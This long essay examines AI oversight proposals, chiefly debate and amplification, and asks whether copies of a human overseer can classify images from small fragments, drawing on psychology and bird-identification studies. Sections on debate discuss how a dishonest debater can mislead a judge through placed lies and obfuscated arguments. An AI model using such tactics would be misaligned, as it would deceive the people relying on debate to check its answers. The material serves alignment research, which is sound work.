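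If Christiano's honest debater could always win, then true claims about a picture can be split into claims simple enough to check. The weak point in his inference is that the debater chose those claims partly by looking at the picture normally, which the rules forbid everyone in the group to do.

Christiano suggested how a group might manage without a guide when he discussed translation in the comments on *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*. To interpret a sentence, a copy would try every way of splitting it in two. It would ask other copies for the most plausible meanings of each part, then ask which combinations made sense together. He acknowledged that working through the whole tree of questions would be exponentially slow.

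A group could similarly list "ear", "cushion" and "shadow" as possible readings of a dark patch in a picture, then keep those that fit the patches around it. Christiano said his confidence about translation also came from a game, in which one person names a task that seems hard to split and he suggests a way to split it. He found it very hard to get stuck. As in the pixel game, the person making the suggestions could see the whole problem.

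### Making the search cheaper

A group of copies can avoid reading most of the picture by starting with a rough view. Suppose the copies divide the photograph into 1,024 blocks of 32 by 32 pixels and sample ten pixels from each, which takes 10,240 readings. The average shades of the blocks form a tiny picture in which the dark cat stands out from the pale sofa. If the cat's outline crosses 60 blocks, the copies can read those in full, which takes another 61,440 readings. The total is about 7% of the photograph.

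The saving depends on the rough view containing a hint of what matters. Whiskers are only a pixel or two wide, so they would disappear in the averages, and a black cat on a black sofa might too.

The group could also learn where to look. A commenter on *Prize for probable problems* described how this might work for any tree search. The group first solves small problems by trying every branch. A model learns from the results which branches rarely contain anything useful. With this model as its assistant, the group can skip those branches and search a deeper tree, and the next model learns from that search. Before opening any branch, a copy asks how likely each one is to contain a solution, then tries the most promising first.

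If the model could always rule out one half of a picture, the group would reach the right pixel in 20 steps, as in a debate. If it could rule out a half only every other time, the group would follow an average of 1.5 branches at each step and reach about 3,300 pixels (1.5²⁰), or about 1/300 of the picture. In the worst case, the model's estimates are useless and the group has to search the whole picture.

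Christiano regards AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and other board games, as a special case of amplification. AlphaZero explores a small part of the tree of possible moves, trains a network to imitate the result, and uses the improved network to search further. But it has exact rules for deciding who won a game, while a group looking for an ear has no such rule unless somebody has already explained what counts as an ear.

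Another commenter doubted that what the model learns on small problems would carry over to larger ones. The commenter gave the example of a search for a string of bits, where the model might discover that it can nearly always predict the first bit and so halve the work. But if a copy splits a longer problem by fixing the first bit, that discovery no longer helps, and each half takes as long as before.

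Images could cause the same problem. A model trained on thumbnails might identify cats by looking for two dark peaks side by side, which won't help a copy that asks about only the left half. The reply was that only some of these shortcuts need to carry over, and that a general question such as "How likely is this part to contain a solution?" might preserve enough of their value.

With distillation, the group doesn't have to run the full tree. One participant in the discussion of *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* expected that tree to be "exorbitant" and thought the real constraint was that all the subtasks together must not be much harder for a model to learn than the original task.

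A critic replied with the example of predicting a property of a molecule. An overseer who knows quantum mechanics would naturally split this task into the steps of a simulation, but the property might be much easier for a network to learn than the simulation. The answer was that the group should look for whatever structure lets an ordinary network make the prediction.

Cats could be a similar case. To follow Alice's argument, the model has to learn to judge whether an edge is straight, whether two edges meet in a corner, and whether two corners belong to the same animal. An ordinary network might learn to recognise the cat more easily. We can't use the pixel game to find out which is easier to learn, because people already know how to do both.

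### What the complexity results prove

The formal argument for debate concerns what a judge with limited computing power can check. The judge is limited to polynomial time, which means its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube.

In consultancy, a single AI system proposes an answer and chooses the evidence the judge sees, without an opponent. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* explains that a judge can then verify only tasks in the class NP, where a correct answer can come with a certificate, meaning evidence that the judge can check in polynomial time. A completed sudoku is an example, since checking the grid is much easier than filling it in.

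An opponent lets the judge handle harder questions. The judge now accepts an answer only if it survives every possible rebuttal. With more turns, the question becomes whether Alice can open with a statement that leaves her a winning response to whatever Bob replies, and so on through each later turn. Questions about forced wins in board games have the same form.

Irving and colleagues showed that debates of this kind can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

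The result assumes that both debaters play optimally. If Alice has a winning reply but fails to find it, the judge may choose the wrong answer. Finding that reply could take far more computation than either debater has, just as a chess player can know that a forced win exists without knowing which move to make.

The step from NP to PSPACE matters less for pictures than it might seem, because a polynomial-time judge with a copy of an image classifier could run it without any debaters. Debate is useful here because the judge has to read so little of the picture.

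Suppose Alice and Bob have both run the linear classifier for handwritten digits, which takes a group 31,387 calls, and disagree about the total for "seven". Each gives the running total after 392 of the 784 products. If the running totals differ, the mistake is in the first half of the list. Otherwise, it is in the second. Halving the list ten times leaves one product and one addition, which the judge can check by looking up one weight and one pixel.

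The same method works for ResNet-50, which would take a group about 20 billion calls. The debaters trace a disagreement about its answer back through some 50 layers. In each layer, they find the disputed term in a sum of at most a few thousand terms by halving the sum up to 13 times, so the whole dispute takes fewer than 700 exchanges.

Only the judge does less work this way. Both debaters have to run the entire network first, and the judge has to accept its weights. The debate can establish that ResNet-50 classifies a particular photograph as "cat", but the judge needs some other reason to believe that ResNet-50 identifies cats reliably.

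Later work has paid more attention to how much computation an honest debater needs. According to *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, doubly efficient debate aims to let an honest debater win without using more computation than a dishonest one. This is partly a response to obfuscated arguments, in which the dishonest debater gives a long and complicated case for a wrong answer and neither side knows which step is mistaken. Any particular step is probably correct, so the honest debater can say only that there must be an error somewhere.

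Alice doesn't have this problem with the linear classifier, because she has calculated every running total and can see where Bob's numbers differ from hers. She would have the problem if Bob combined 200 measurements of the animal's face in a long statistical argument that it was a dog. She could check each measurement against the picture, but the mistake might be in how he combined them.

Under the new aim, the honest debater must be able to find a winning reply with limited resources, so it is no longer enough that one exists. This is closer to the position of an amplified group, which must also find good claims with limited resources. But the group has to start without an answer to defend, so it would not know how to begin even if it had an efficient strategy for an honest debater.

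### What happened when people played

People have also played a cat-versus-dog version of the game. It has two debaters and a judge, and a coin toss decides which debater will be honest. The debaters can draw boxes to show the judge where things are, and each may reveal one pixel. A player who had won many of these games wrote about them in 2018.

In this player's experience, the boxes conveyed most of the information. Cats and dogs have such different faces that a judge who knew where the eyes and nose were could usually tell them apart, so the liar had to put one of those features in the wrong place. With one dark-furred cat, the player thought a liar could claim that a patch on the chest was the nose and that the animal was a chocolate Labrador.

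A single pixel seldom helped, and the player found it reliable only for the shape of the pupil. If one debater draws a tall, narrow box and the other draws a square one, some pixel must be inside one box and outside the other. Whiskers are good evidence of a cat, but a light pixel could equally be white fur or a reflection, and describing a whisker would take a long row of little boxes.

In one game, a debater gave a pixel's true colour, dark grey, but misled the judge by saying it was part of the pupil. The opponent answered by revealing a nearly black pixel right beside it, which was the real pupil. On the scale of 16 shades, the two pixels would be about 4 and 0.

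Honest debaters had an advantage when everyone talked fast. They could point out the eyes, ears and paws immediately, while a liar had to consider whether each new lie fit the others. The player suspected that this advantage would shrink if the liar had a tool for finding a similar photograph of the other animal to describe instead.

Knowledge of cats and dogs also decided some games. The player once won with a tortoiseshell cat by showing the judge where the different colours were and explaining that dogs never have that pattern. A judge who didn't know this had to trust the player, who could have invented a similar fact that no pixel would disprove. In another game, the player was the judge, and both debaters agreed on a coloration that the player believed only dogs could have, so the debater arguing for a cat had apparently conceded without realising it.

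One drawing was so ambiguous that one debater thought it was a cat and the other thought it was a dog. Each believed the coin had assigned him to lie, so both argued against their own opinion. They could agree about every pixel and still disagree about what the pink nose and large round pupils meant. The player worried that such real uncertainty would make debate much less effective, but was more optimistic about debate after playing.

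Most replies to the account were about how much a pixel can prove. One commenter repeated the argument that debaters can describe as many pixels as they like, because any lie risks exposure. The player answered that a liar could tell many small lies, such as calling a light grey pixel "medium grey". A liar could even describe an adversarial example whose changes are spread over all the pixels, so that no single pixel's description would be very far from the truth.

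The commenter replied that debaters should give exact numbers. This largely answers the worry about small lies, since a judge who reads shade 9 can reject a claim of shade 8 as easily as a claim of shade 2. The player pointed out that if both debaters recited every pixel, the honest one would be certain to win, but that this only makes sense when the judge has time to spare.

Exact pixel values don't help resolve disagreements about meaning. If Alice says a dark patch is the nose and Bob says it is fur on the chest, they can still agree on the shade of every pixel in it. An amplified group has no opposing player, but it must also choose between such descriptions, and a copy that reads six pixels cannot tell which is right. Other copies would have to find the eyes and the outline of the head, and someone would have to know where a nose belongs in relation to them.

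The commenter accepted that a judge needs enough expertise to weigh such inferences, and suggested that an honest debater could sometimes supply it by pointing to a textbook. But a textbook can help only with differences that someone has put into words. Wei Dai's objection to Christiano's inference was that people can tell two similar faces apart without being able to explain how.

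## Whether people can put what they see into small explicit pieces

Dai replied to Christiano that the pixel game can determine whether an image belongs to a category only if the overseer or judge explicitly understands what distinguishes that category from others. People have words for many of the differences between cats and dogs, but often lack words for the subtle differences between two people who look alike.

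In experiments, psychologists have asked people to describe faces and to recognise pictures reduced to a few pixels. Computer vision researchers have asked people who know nothing about birds to identify species by answering simple questions.

### Translation and similar faces

Dai's first example was translation, where translators can apply their knowledge only to whole sentences. If a story about a snowball fight contains the sentence "I saw her duck", a fluent translator picks the verb for bending down and may never think of the bird. If one copy reads only "her duck" and another reads only "snowball", neither has all the information the translator used.

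The copies may not notice that something is missing. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai pointed out that people with a shallow understanding of a language often fail to see that a sentence is ambiguous, so he expected the group to take requests too literally. A copy that sees six dark pixels might likewise report fur without considering that the pixels could be a shadow.

When two people look alike, it is hard to give a reason for saying which of them is in a photograph. Suppose Alice and Bob play the pixel game with a photograph of Ruth, who looks very like her cousin Helen. Alice says it is Ruth. She has to support this with a simpler claim, and "it looks like her" isn't something the judge can check against a pixel. She could say that the eyes are 62 pixels apart and the mouth is 48 pixels wide. Bob can agree with both measurements and still say it is Helen, because the judge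 doesn't know which woman they fit. A judge who knew both women could tell by looking at the whole photograph, but the rules forbid that.

The two faces must differ in some measurable way, or nobody could tell them apart. A program could therefore find the difference in the pixels, and a group of copies could run the program. So the objection applies to the test of knowledge but not to the test of computation, because the overseer uses the difference without knowing what it is. Christiano answers that the group can learn such things from outside sources.

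People may also be able to use knowledge on a small input even if they can't state it. English speakers can choose between "strong" and "powerful" in "strong tea" and "powerful engine" after reading two or three words, though few could give a rule for the choice. A low-bandwidth copy could therefore do the same, and a lookup table could list the answers. Faces seem harder, because people can't state the difference between Ruth's face and Helen's and probably can't see it in a fragment either.

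### Describing a face

*Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy* describes the best-known experiment on putting faces into words. In 1990, the psychologists Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a 30-second video of a bank robbery. Half of them then described the robber. Everyone tried to pick him out of eight photographs, and those who had described him did worse. Psychologists call this effect verbal overshadowing. A meta-analysis by Meissner and Brigham and a later large-scale study both confirmed it.

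Dehon, Vanootighem and Brédart (2013), in *Verbal overshadowing of face memory does occur in children too!*, ran two experiments with adults and with children aged 7–8, 10–11 and 13–14. They found that describing a face made both children and adults worse at identifying it later, an effect some earlier studies had not found in children. They found no association between how accurately people described a face and whether they later identified it. We would expect this if people recognise faces using knowledge that their descriptions don't contain, though other explanations are possible.

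*Verbal Overshadowing of Memories for Fencing Movements Is Mediated by Expertise* sets out two causes that Schooler proposed for verbal overshadowing. Describing something might create a verbal memory that is less accurate than the visual one and interferes with it. Or it might make people attend to separate details, when recognising a face requires seeing it as a whole. The effect is most likely when someone is better at perceiving something than at talking about it, as most people are with faces, and it doesn't occur when the two skills are about equal.

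*Remembering Social Events* leans towards the attention-based explanation. It notes that, according to most research, the focus on detail carries over into the recognition test, while the stored memory of the face doesn't necessarily change. If that is right, it is discouraging for low-bandwidth copies, which can attend only to details.

Verbal overshadowing supports Dai less than it seems to. It affects the person who gave the description, but a group can have one copy describe a face and another identify it. *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship* (2026) also notes that describing a face sometimes helps people recognise it and sometimes hinders them. The main question for the group is how much information the words carry from one copy to another.

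*Let's talk about faces* comes closer to measuring this. It adapted a test in which people look at two photographs and decide whether they show the same person. In the spoken version, two partners each saw one photograph and had to decide by talking. They were right 72% of the time, about 10% below the accuracy of people who saw both photographs, which was therefore about 80%. Guessing would give 50%, so the partners kept roughly 70% of the advantage over guessing that people had when they saw both photographs.

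That is better than one would expect from Dai's example. These people had not learned any special vocabulary for faces, yet they could convey most of what the task required. But the whole loss came from pairs of photographs that showed different people. Partners were too ready to say that the faces matched, possibly because someone who hears a feature described tends to find it in their own photograph. These errors matter most for the objection, because telling Ruth from Helen means noticing that two similar faces belong to different people.

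A group of copies might avoid some of these errors. Two copies could each write down the shape of the nose in one photograph before hearing anything about the other, and a third could compare their reports. The partners in the experiment apparently talked freely, so we can't tell how much this would help.

The result is relevant to the group as a whole, because it concerns how well people can combine what they know by exchanging words, but not to a single low-bandwidth copy, since each partner could see a complete face.

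### Recognising a picture from a few pixels

Searston, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *How Low Can You Go?*, tested how people cope with very small inputs. They reduced pictures of birds, faces and paintings to eight sizes, from 128 by 128 pixels down to a single pixel, then enlarged them all to fill the same area on the screen.

Fifty psychology students took part in the first experiment. In each block they saw 12 pictures for four seconds each. They then saw a second set of 12, half of them repeats, and judged whether each was old or new. A second group of 50 saw pictures in pairs and judged whether the two came from the same category. The categories were owls and hawks, men and women, and cubist and impressionist paintings, but nobody told the students this. Each student judged 768 pairs.

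The scores below run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect performance. The figures in the bits column were calculated for this report, assuming 24 bits per coloured pixel.

| Size of picture | Bits | Remembering a picture | Telling categories apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 24 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| 2 × 2 | 96 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 4 × 4 | 384 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 16 × 16 | 6,144 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 32 × 32 | 24,576 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
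| 128 × 128 | 393,216 | 0.89 | 0.73 |

People could recognise an image from one pixel only in the sense that they remembered seeing that coloured square a minute earlier. Searston and colleagues balanced the categories between old and new pictures, so knowing that a square came from an owl would not have helped. The memory scores therefore don't measure whether anyone can classify a picture from one pixel.

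The category scores are relevant here, and they are poor. With one pixel, scores did not differ reliably from guessing on the main statistical test (p = 0.070), but they did on a second test that makes fewer assumptions (p = 0.033). With four pixels, people scored reliably but only slightly above chance.

Those two sizes are also the only ones a low-bandwidth copy could read in full colour. The limit of 10⁸ possible inputs is about 27 bits, enough for one coloured pixel, and the limit of 10³⁰ is about 100 bits, enough for four. The scores are low even for large pictures, probably because people had to guess what kind of category the researchers had in mind. With four pixels, people's advantage over guessing was about a quarter of what it was with the largest pictures.

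Taking a majority vote of many weak guesses helps less when the guesses tend to be wrong together, as they would here. If 101 copies each looked at a different set of four pixels, were right 55% of the time and made independent errors, the vote would be right about 84% of the time. But at the smallest sizes, the owls and hawks appeared as different shades of green and brown, and some of that colour must come from the background. A hawk in front of dark trees could mislead nearly all the copies at once.

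Searston and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by the vision researcher Antonio Torralba, in which 28 people sorted 240 scenes into 12 categories such as kitchen, office, forest and beach. With coloured pictures of 4 by 4 pixels, people were right 18.4% of the time, against 8.3% for guessing. With 32 by 32 pixels, they were right 81.8% of the time. People can therefore recognise most scenes at a glance from a picture that small, but it still takes about 250 times as many bits as the more generous limit allows a single copy to see.

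These experiments spread their few pixels across the whole scene. A copy could instead look at a small patch in full detail. Players of the pixel game found that one pixel could be enough to determine the shape of a pupil. A well-chosen patch may be much more informative than a thumbnail of the same size, but someone has to choose which patch to look at.

### When something else chooses what people see

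Another experiment seems to show that people need very little information. *Pragmatic Image Compression for Human-in-the-Loop Decision-Making* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2021) describes PICO, a system that compresses a picture by keeping only what affects a person's response to it.

PICO converts the picture into a list of features and selects which ones to send. A generative model, which has learned what such pictures usually look like, fills in the missing features at random and draws a complete picture. A person looks at it and responds. Another network is trained to predict from the response whether the person saw the original or the compressed version, and the compressor learns to make responses to the two versions impossible to distinguish.

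Reddy and colleagues tried this with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Some read handwritten digits, some judged whether a person's eyes were covered, and some picked out cars that looked like they cost less than $20,000. For each task, the researchers counted how often people responded the same way to the compressed and original versions of 100 new pictures. PICO needed between a quarter and a half as many bits as methods that ignored how people responded. It kept the digit but changed the handwriting, and when the question was about covered eyes, it kept the glasses but changed the face.

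In another test, 12 people drove a car in a video game while PICO sent only 85 bits per frame. All 12 got further along the road than when the system chose features at random, and on average they did about as well as with uncompressed pictures.

Eighty-five bits allow about 4 × 10²⁵ messages, which is within the upper limit for a low-bandwidth overseer. The drivers saw a larger variety of pictures than this because PICO filled in the missing features at random, but a designer could fix those features. So a copy could look at whole pictures instead of isolated pixels and stay within the size limit, provided the pictures came from a small enough fixed catalogue.

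Something then has to choose the right picture from the catalogue, and in PICO a neural network does this after processing the whole original. Naming one of ten digits takes fewer than four bits, so a compressor that has recognized a scrawled seven could send a neat seven, and a person who read it correctly would add nothing to the classification.

PICO's results therefore concern only the last reader in a chain. They can't show that a group could classify the picture without a network that had already seen all of it. The training method also raises a security concern, because it teaches a network to draw pictures that produce a chosen response in a person. Reddy and colleagues chose the response the person would have given to the original picture, but an attacker could choose a different one.

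### Naming a bird by answering questions

Bird identification tests whether answers to small questions can be combined to identify a category. Most people can't tell a Myrtle warbler from other warblers, but they can say whether a bird has a black belly or a hooked bill. In 2010, Steve Branson and colleagues built a system that asks such questions, as in the game Twenty Questions, and combines the answers with a computer's analysis of the photograph.

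The first version used 6,033 photographs of 200 species and 25 questions with 288 possible answers, taken from an online field guide. *Data Sets and Crowdsourcing*, a set of slides by Hays, reports that computer vision alone identified 19% of the birds, people's answers alone 66%, and the two together 69%. Adding computer vision also reduced the average number of questions needed from 11.11 to 6.43. *Object Recognition with Human in the Loop Intelligent Frameworks* (2019) attributes the 66% to vision and answers together, but Hays's account is more convincing because it gives separate figures for answers alone and for answers combined with vision.

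If the 66% accuracy came from the answers alone, it is the best evidence among these studies that small pieces can be enough to classify an image. Guessing would give 0.5%, and the people answering didn't need to know any species names.

The system combines the answers by probability. If c is a species and a₁, a₂ and so on are the answers, then

P(c | answers) ∝ P(c) × P(a₁ | c) × P(a₂ | c) × …

P(a₁ | c) is how often people give answer a₁ about species c, whether or not it is correct. Suppose two species are equally likely at the start, and people call the belly white in 90% of pictures of species A and 30% of pictures of species B. The answer "white" makes A three times as likely as B. If the user then says the bill is hooked, an answer people give for 10% of pictures of A and 20% of pictures of B, A is still 1.5 times as likely as B. Matching the answers against a field guide that listed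 A as having a straight bill would have ruled A out.

Low-bandwidth copies could easily do this part of the work. If they stored the probabilities as eight-bit logarithms, each step would add one logarithm to a running total of at most 13 bits, so there would be about two million possible inputs per step. Twenty-five answers and 200 species would take 5,000 steps. But the copies would need a table of how people answer for each species, which the researchers estimated from labelled photographs.

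Branson, Van Horn and colleagues (2014), in *The Ignorant Led by the Blind*, extended the system to 11,788 photographs and 312 yes-or-no attributes. They collected answers from Mechanical Turk workers for every photograph and used those answers to simulate sessions. If users' answers had always matched the expert description of the species, about eight questions would have been enough to identify every bird. That is close to the theoretical minimum, since eight yes-or-no questions can distinguish at most 256 species.

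Real answers were much less orderly. Workers disagreed, for example, about whether a bird was brown or buff. When the system treated their answers as strictly correct and used no computer vision, its accuracy levelled off at around 20%, because a single answer that differed from the expert description eliminated the right species. Accuracy rose well above this once the system took account of how people actually answer. In one case, workers gave wrong colours for the belly, the breast and the bird as a whole, and the system still found the species. In another, it failed without computer vision even after 60 questions.

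The criteria here were explicit and sufficient to separate all 200 species, but they were hard to apply. Anyone can state that a species has a buff belly, but people learn from examples which bellies count as buff. Dai's problem can therefore recur inside a subquestion that looks simple. Combining answers in a way that tolerates mistakes reduces the damage, though it takes more answers to reach the same accuracy.

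### What happened with real users

The simulations also assumed that users would recognise the right species as soon as the system suggested it. To test the whole process, Branson and colleagues asked 27 people to identify ten birds each. The 20 who had no experience of birdwatching or the system got 54% right, in an average of 73.7 seconds. Computer vision alone was about 30% accurate at the time. Five people also tried an existing online field guide, which took them an average of 219 seconds and led to larger mistakes.

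Three expert birders, two of them among the best in the world, used the same system and got 93% right in an average of 31.9 seconds. The sample is very small, with three people and ten photographs each, but a gap of 39 percentage points is hard to explain by chance.

Branson and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the end of a session, when the user sees example photographs of a suggested species and decides whether to accept it. Novices often accepted a similar but wrong species, particularly among the sparrows. Experts know which other species a bird might be, and can tell when a suggestion isn't quite right. The novices may also have stopped early, because the researchers told them to weigh mistakes against time. An error of one step in biological classification, such as the wrong species within the right genus, counted the same as 45 seconds of their time.

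This final comparison requires judging whole pictures, which a low-bandwidth copy couldn't do, so even the 54% depends partly on something the rules forbid. The answers to the individual questions do too, since every user had the whole photograph on the screen. To answer "Is the belly white?", a copy would need other copies to find the belly first and then to account for the lighting, because the pixels of a white belly in shade may all be grey.

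The study therefore shows that the whole system can identify a bird from people's answers to simple questions, even if those people couldn't have named it, provided that each of them can see the whole bird. It doesn't show that a copy who sees only six pixels could answer the questions.

Combining answers could also work less well with copies of one overseer than with a crowd of workers. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016), a survey of how researchers use paid workers, points out that Branson's method assumes that errors in different answers are independent, and that people make mistakes equally often on every picture. A bird in deep shadow breaks both assumptions, because its belly, breast and wings all look darker than they are. Copies of one overseer would also all draw the line between brown and buff in the same place, whereas a crowd includes people who see colours differently.

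### Where stated criteria run out

Birds are a favourable case because birdwatchers have long written down how to tell them apart. Cats and dogs are probably a favourable case too, since players of the pixel game could name several features that distinguish them. Explaining how to tell whether a person is wearing glasses is easier still.

Researchers can now ask AI systems such questions as well as people. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) turns the annotations on the same 11,788 bird photographs into 824,104 questions for models that take both pictures and text. Some ask for the colour of a wing or the length of a bill. Others ask for the bird's name at one of four levels of detail, from "gull" to *Larus californicus*. A model that can name a species but not describe it would have the same kind of knowledge that Dai attributes to people. But the test treats the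 annotators' answers as correct, and Branson and colleagues found that such answers often disagree with expert descriptions, so a model might lose a point for saying "buff" when the annotator had said "brown".

Experts' knowledge can also be easier to show than to state. Sparrows may look identical to novices until someone shows them where to look. *Making a Bird AI Expert Work for You and Me* (2021) describes software that learns which regions of a photograph matter to an expert but not to a novice, and displays them without words. The researchers gave 200 people 300 recognition tasks each, in which the wrong choices ranged from birds of a different order to close relatives in the same family. They based their later experiments on 50 of these people and report that seeing the regions helped people with different levels of expertise recognise birds they had missed before.

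In an amplified group, a pointer to part of a picture could serve the same purpose. An overseer who couldn't describe the difference between two sparrows might still be able to say that it is around the eye. This would tell the copies where to look, but they would still have to work out what to look for.

People have trouble with even simple questions about trees. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* explains that most people can neither name a tree's species nor reliably describe its attributes. In 2014, Lee and Crandall built a system that instead asks people which other trees look similar to the one in the picture. People can answer that without stating any criterion, but only by comparing whole pictures. A low-bandwidth group would first have to decide which details make two trees similar, and the overseer can't state what those details are.

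Ruth and Helen are an even harder case, because no field guide covers them and nobody has listed questions worth asking. Branson and colleagues found it relatively easy to choose attributes for birds because field guides already existed. They left open how to find attributes for subjects without guides.

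## Learning a category from labelled examples instead of from the overseer

Christiano accepts that the group will lose some of the overseer's skills and wants it to learn from outside sources instead. In Dai's translation example, enough rounds of amplification might leave a system that knew no French and could only suggest using a dictionary. But the knowledge it then gained from outside could be as rich as any that an ordinary AI system stores. Outside sources bring their own risks, and Christiano claims only to have separated the problem of handling them from the problem of training the system.

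For pictures, the natural outside source is a set of labelled photographs. Suppose Ruth's family supplies 200 photographs, half of Ruth and half of her cousin Helen, each labelled with the right name. Nobody has to explain how the two faces differ, which people find hard. The group has to find the difference itself, though no copy may look at a whole face.

### Proposing rules and counting errors

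The photographs and numbers in this example are imaginary. The example assumes that some copies have already found the eyes, nose and mouth in every photograph and taken 50 measurements of each face. This is a large assumption, because a group without a guide has trouble finding even an ear.

One copy proposes a rule, such as "It is Ruth if the eyes are more than 60 pixels apart". For each photograph, another copy reads the measurement and the limit and answers "Ruth" or "Helen". The next copy compares that answer with the name on the photograph and adds one to the error count if they differ. After all 200 photographs, a copy compares the error count with the lowest so far, and the group keeps the better rule and tries a new one.

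| Rule for calling a face Ruth | Errors in 200 photographs |
|---|---|
| The eyes are more than 60 pixels apart | 88 |
| The distance between the eyes is more than 1.3 times the width of the mouth | 46 |
| The same, but using the length of the nose when the person is smiling | 20 |
| The background is dark | 18 |

A face looks smaller when it is further from the camera, so the 60-pixel rule is hardly better than guessing, which would give about 100 errors. Dividing by the width of the mouth corrects for distance. But a smile widens the mouth, so the next rule treats smiling faces differently. A copy could think of the correction for smiling without seeing either woman, because "What can change the width of a mouth?" is a short question with a familiar answer.

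The group could also try every rule of this kind. Fifty measurements make 1,225 pairs, and 20 possible limits for each ratio give 24,500 rules. Testing them all takes about ten million calls. At 30 seconds a call, one person would need about 40 years of work, while a computer that looked up ten million answers a second would need about one second.

With so many rules, some will do well by luck. Even if all 24,500 were no better than separate coin tosses, the best would probably get only about 72 photographs wrong. The group should therefore set some photographs aside and test the winning rule on those. This test doesn't catch the rule about dark backgrounds, which would fail on a photograph of Ruth at lunch. That rule works on the album because the family mostly photographed Ruth in the evening, and the photographs set aside have the same pattern.

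### Adjusting weights or calling a trained network

The difference between two faces may not fit into a short rule. Ordinary image classifiers learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts their weights a little to reduce the error. A group of copies can do this too, since each adjustment is simple arithmetic.

Take a linear classifier that gives each shade xᵢ a weight wᵢ. The copies convert its total into a probability p that the photograph shows Ruth. Let y be 1 if the label is Ruth and 0 if it is Helen. Every weight then changes as follows:

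wᵢ ← wᵢ − η(p − y)xᵢ

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. If the classifier gives a photograph of Helen a 70% chance of being Ruth, p − y is 0.7. The update lowers the weights of the bright pixels, so the same photograph will get a lower score next time.

Photographs of 100 by 100 pixels need 10,000 weights, one per pixel. With 16-bit weights, scoring one photograph and correcting the weights takes about 90,000 calls, so 50 passes through the album take 900 million. But one weight per pixel is unlikely to be enough to tell two similar faces apart. ResNet-50, the deep network in the earlier estimate, would need about 60 billion calls for each photograph, assuming that correcting the weights takes twice as many calls as classifying. Fifty passes would take 600 trillion calls, or nearly two years at ten million a second, while a graphics processor could do the same arithmetic in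 minutes.

The group could instead have someone train a network in the ordinary way and call it as a tool. A copy would send the network a pointer to the photograph and get back a name. One participant in the discussion of *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* suggested that the overseer train such networks in every round of amplification and pass them on to the next, because otherwise people would have to worry about opaque structures in both the group's own rules and the distilled model. The reply was that the scheme might end up looking like this, but amplification would probably still have to reproduce or check most of what the network does implicitly.

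| Method | Cost of learning | What the overseer understands |
|---|---|---|
| Searching readable rules | About 10 million calls, plus the measurements | The rule, and often why it works |
| Gradient descent in small steps | 900 million calls with one weight per pixel, 600 trillion for ResNet-50 | Each piece of arithmetic, but not what the weights mean |
| Calling a trained network | Ordinary training, plus a few hundred calls to test the result | How often the network was right on the test photographs |

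Calling a network also sidesteps the original question, because the group may not use an outside network that reads the whole picture. The group could follow the rules by carrying out gradient descent in small steps, but this would take far more computation and produce weights as opaque as any other network's.

### Tracing a mistake through the questions

A group might also learn from its mistakes without numerical weights. Dai asked what corresponds to gradient descent in meta-execution, for example when customers send back badly translated sentences. Another participant suggested starting from the correct answer and working back down the tree of questions. At each question, a copy works out how the replies it used would have to change to make its result more correct, then passes those corrections down. The group visits each question once, so correcting an answer takes about as much work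 as producing it.

Suppose the group mistakes Helen for Ruth because her eyes are 62 pixels apart and her mouth is only 45 wide. A copy traces the mistake back and finds that Helen was pursing her lips. The group stores the fact that pursed lips make a mouth narrower and looks it up next time. The participant's own example was a system that breaks a vase and then records that vases are breakable.

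Dai objected that the fault might lie in how a copy used the replies, or that several different corrections might each explain the error. The participant suggested changing everything a little and repeating, as gradient descent does, because testing every combination could take exponentially long. Small changes are easier to make to numbers than to facts, such as the one about pursed lips. The participant agreed that cases involving facts might be harder.

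Christiano expected to handle mistakes differently, by adding the new example to a store of experience and relying on whatever method the group uses to make decisions from that experience. He accepted that some trial and error is unavoidable. For example, if a box hides a random circuit of 20 logic gates and reveals only its inputs and outputs, at some point one can only guess and check. But he called searching for whatever works "scary business", because it brings back the usual problems of machine learning. The rule about dark backgrounds is a mild example of what such a search can find.

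### Judging an explanation by plausibility as well as fit

Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, proposed using people's judgement against such rules. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, explained a simplified version with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled set is on snow, so a classifier could learn either that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or that a picture with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky. Both rules fit the labels equally well, but people find the first rule much more plausible, and it still works when a husky is standing on grass.

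Let D be the labelled set, x a photograph, y its label, and Z a proposed explanation. The method looks for the Z with the highest value of

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z),

where the sum covers every photograph in D. Prior(Z) is how plausible people find the explanation before they see the data. P(y | x, Z) is how likely they think the label is for that photograph if they assume the explanation is true. People judge one photograph at a time, and models learn to predict their judgements so that they need not answer every question. Barnes suggests asking people to compare two explanations, since they can't easily put a number on one.

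Once the search has found the best explanation, people use it to label a random sample of the new photographs. A network trained on those labels then labels the rest. The network doesn't have to generalize to photographs without snow, because people have already used the explanation to label photographs of huskies on grass.

The same calculation applies to Ruth and Helen. Suppose people give the rule about faces, with its correction for smiling, a prior of one in a thousand, and the rule about dark backgrounds a prior of one in a million. If each rule is as reliable as its error count suggests, their totals are −71.9 and −74.3 in natural logarithms. The rule about faces has the higher total, even though it makes two more errors.

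With 400 photographs and the same error rates, the totals become −136.9 and −134.8, so the dark-background explanation scores higher. The prior counts only once, but every photograph adds to the other term. People's judgement can therefore decide between two explanations that fit about equally well, as in Barnes's example, but a large collection with a consistent bias can outweigh it.

### Explanations that can hold visual knowledge

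Barnes acknowledges that describing a breed in words is probably much harder than teaching someone with examples. Looking for features that people can name may also work less well than recognising a dog without thinking about it. These are the same difficulties as with Ruth and Helen. Barnes suggests adding diagrams, but her labellers, unlike a low-bandwidth copy, can look at the whole photograph.

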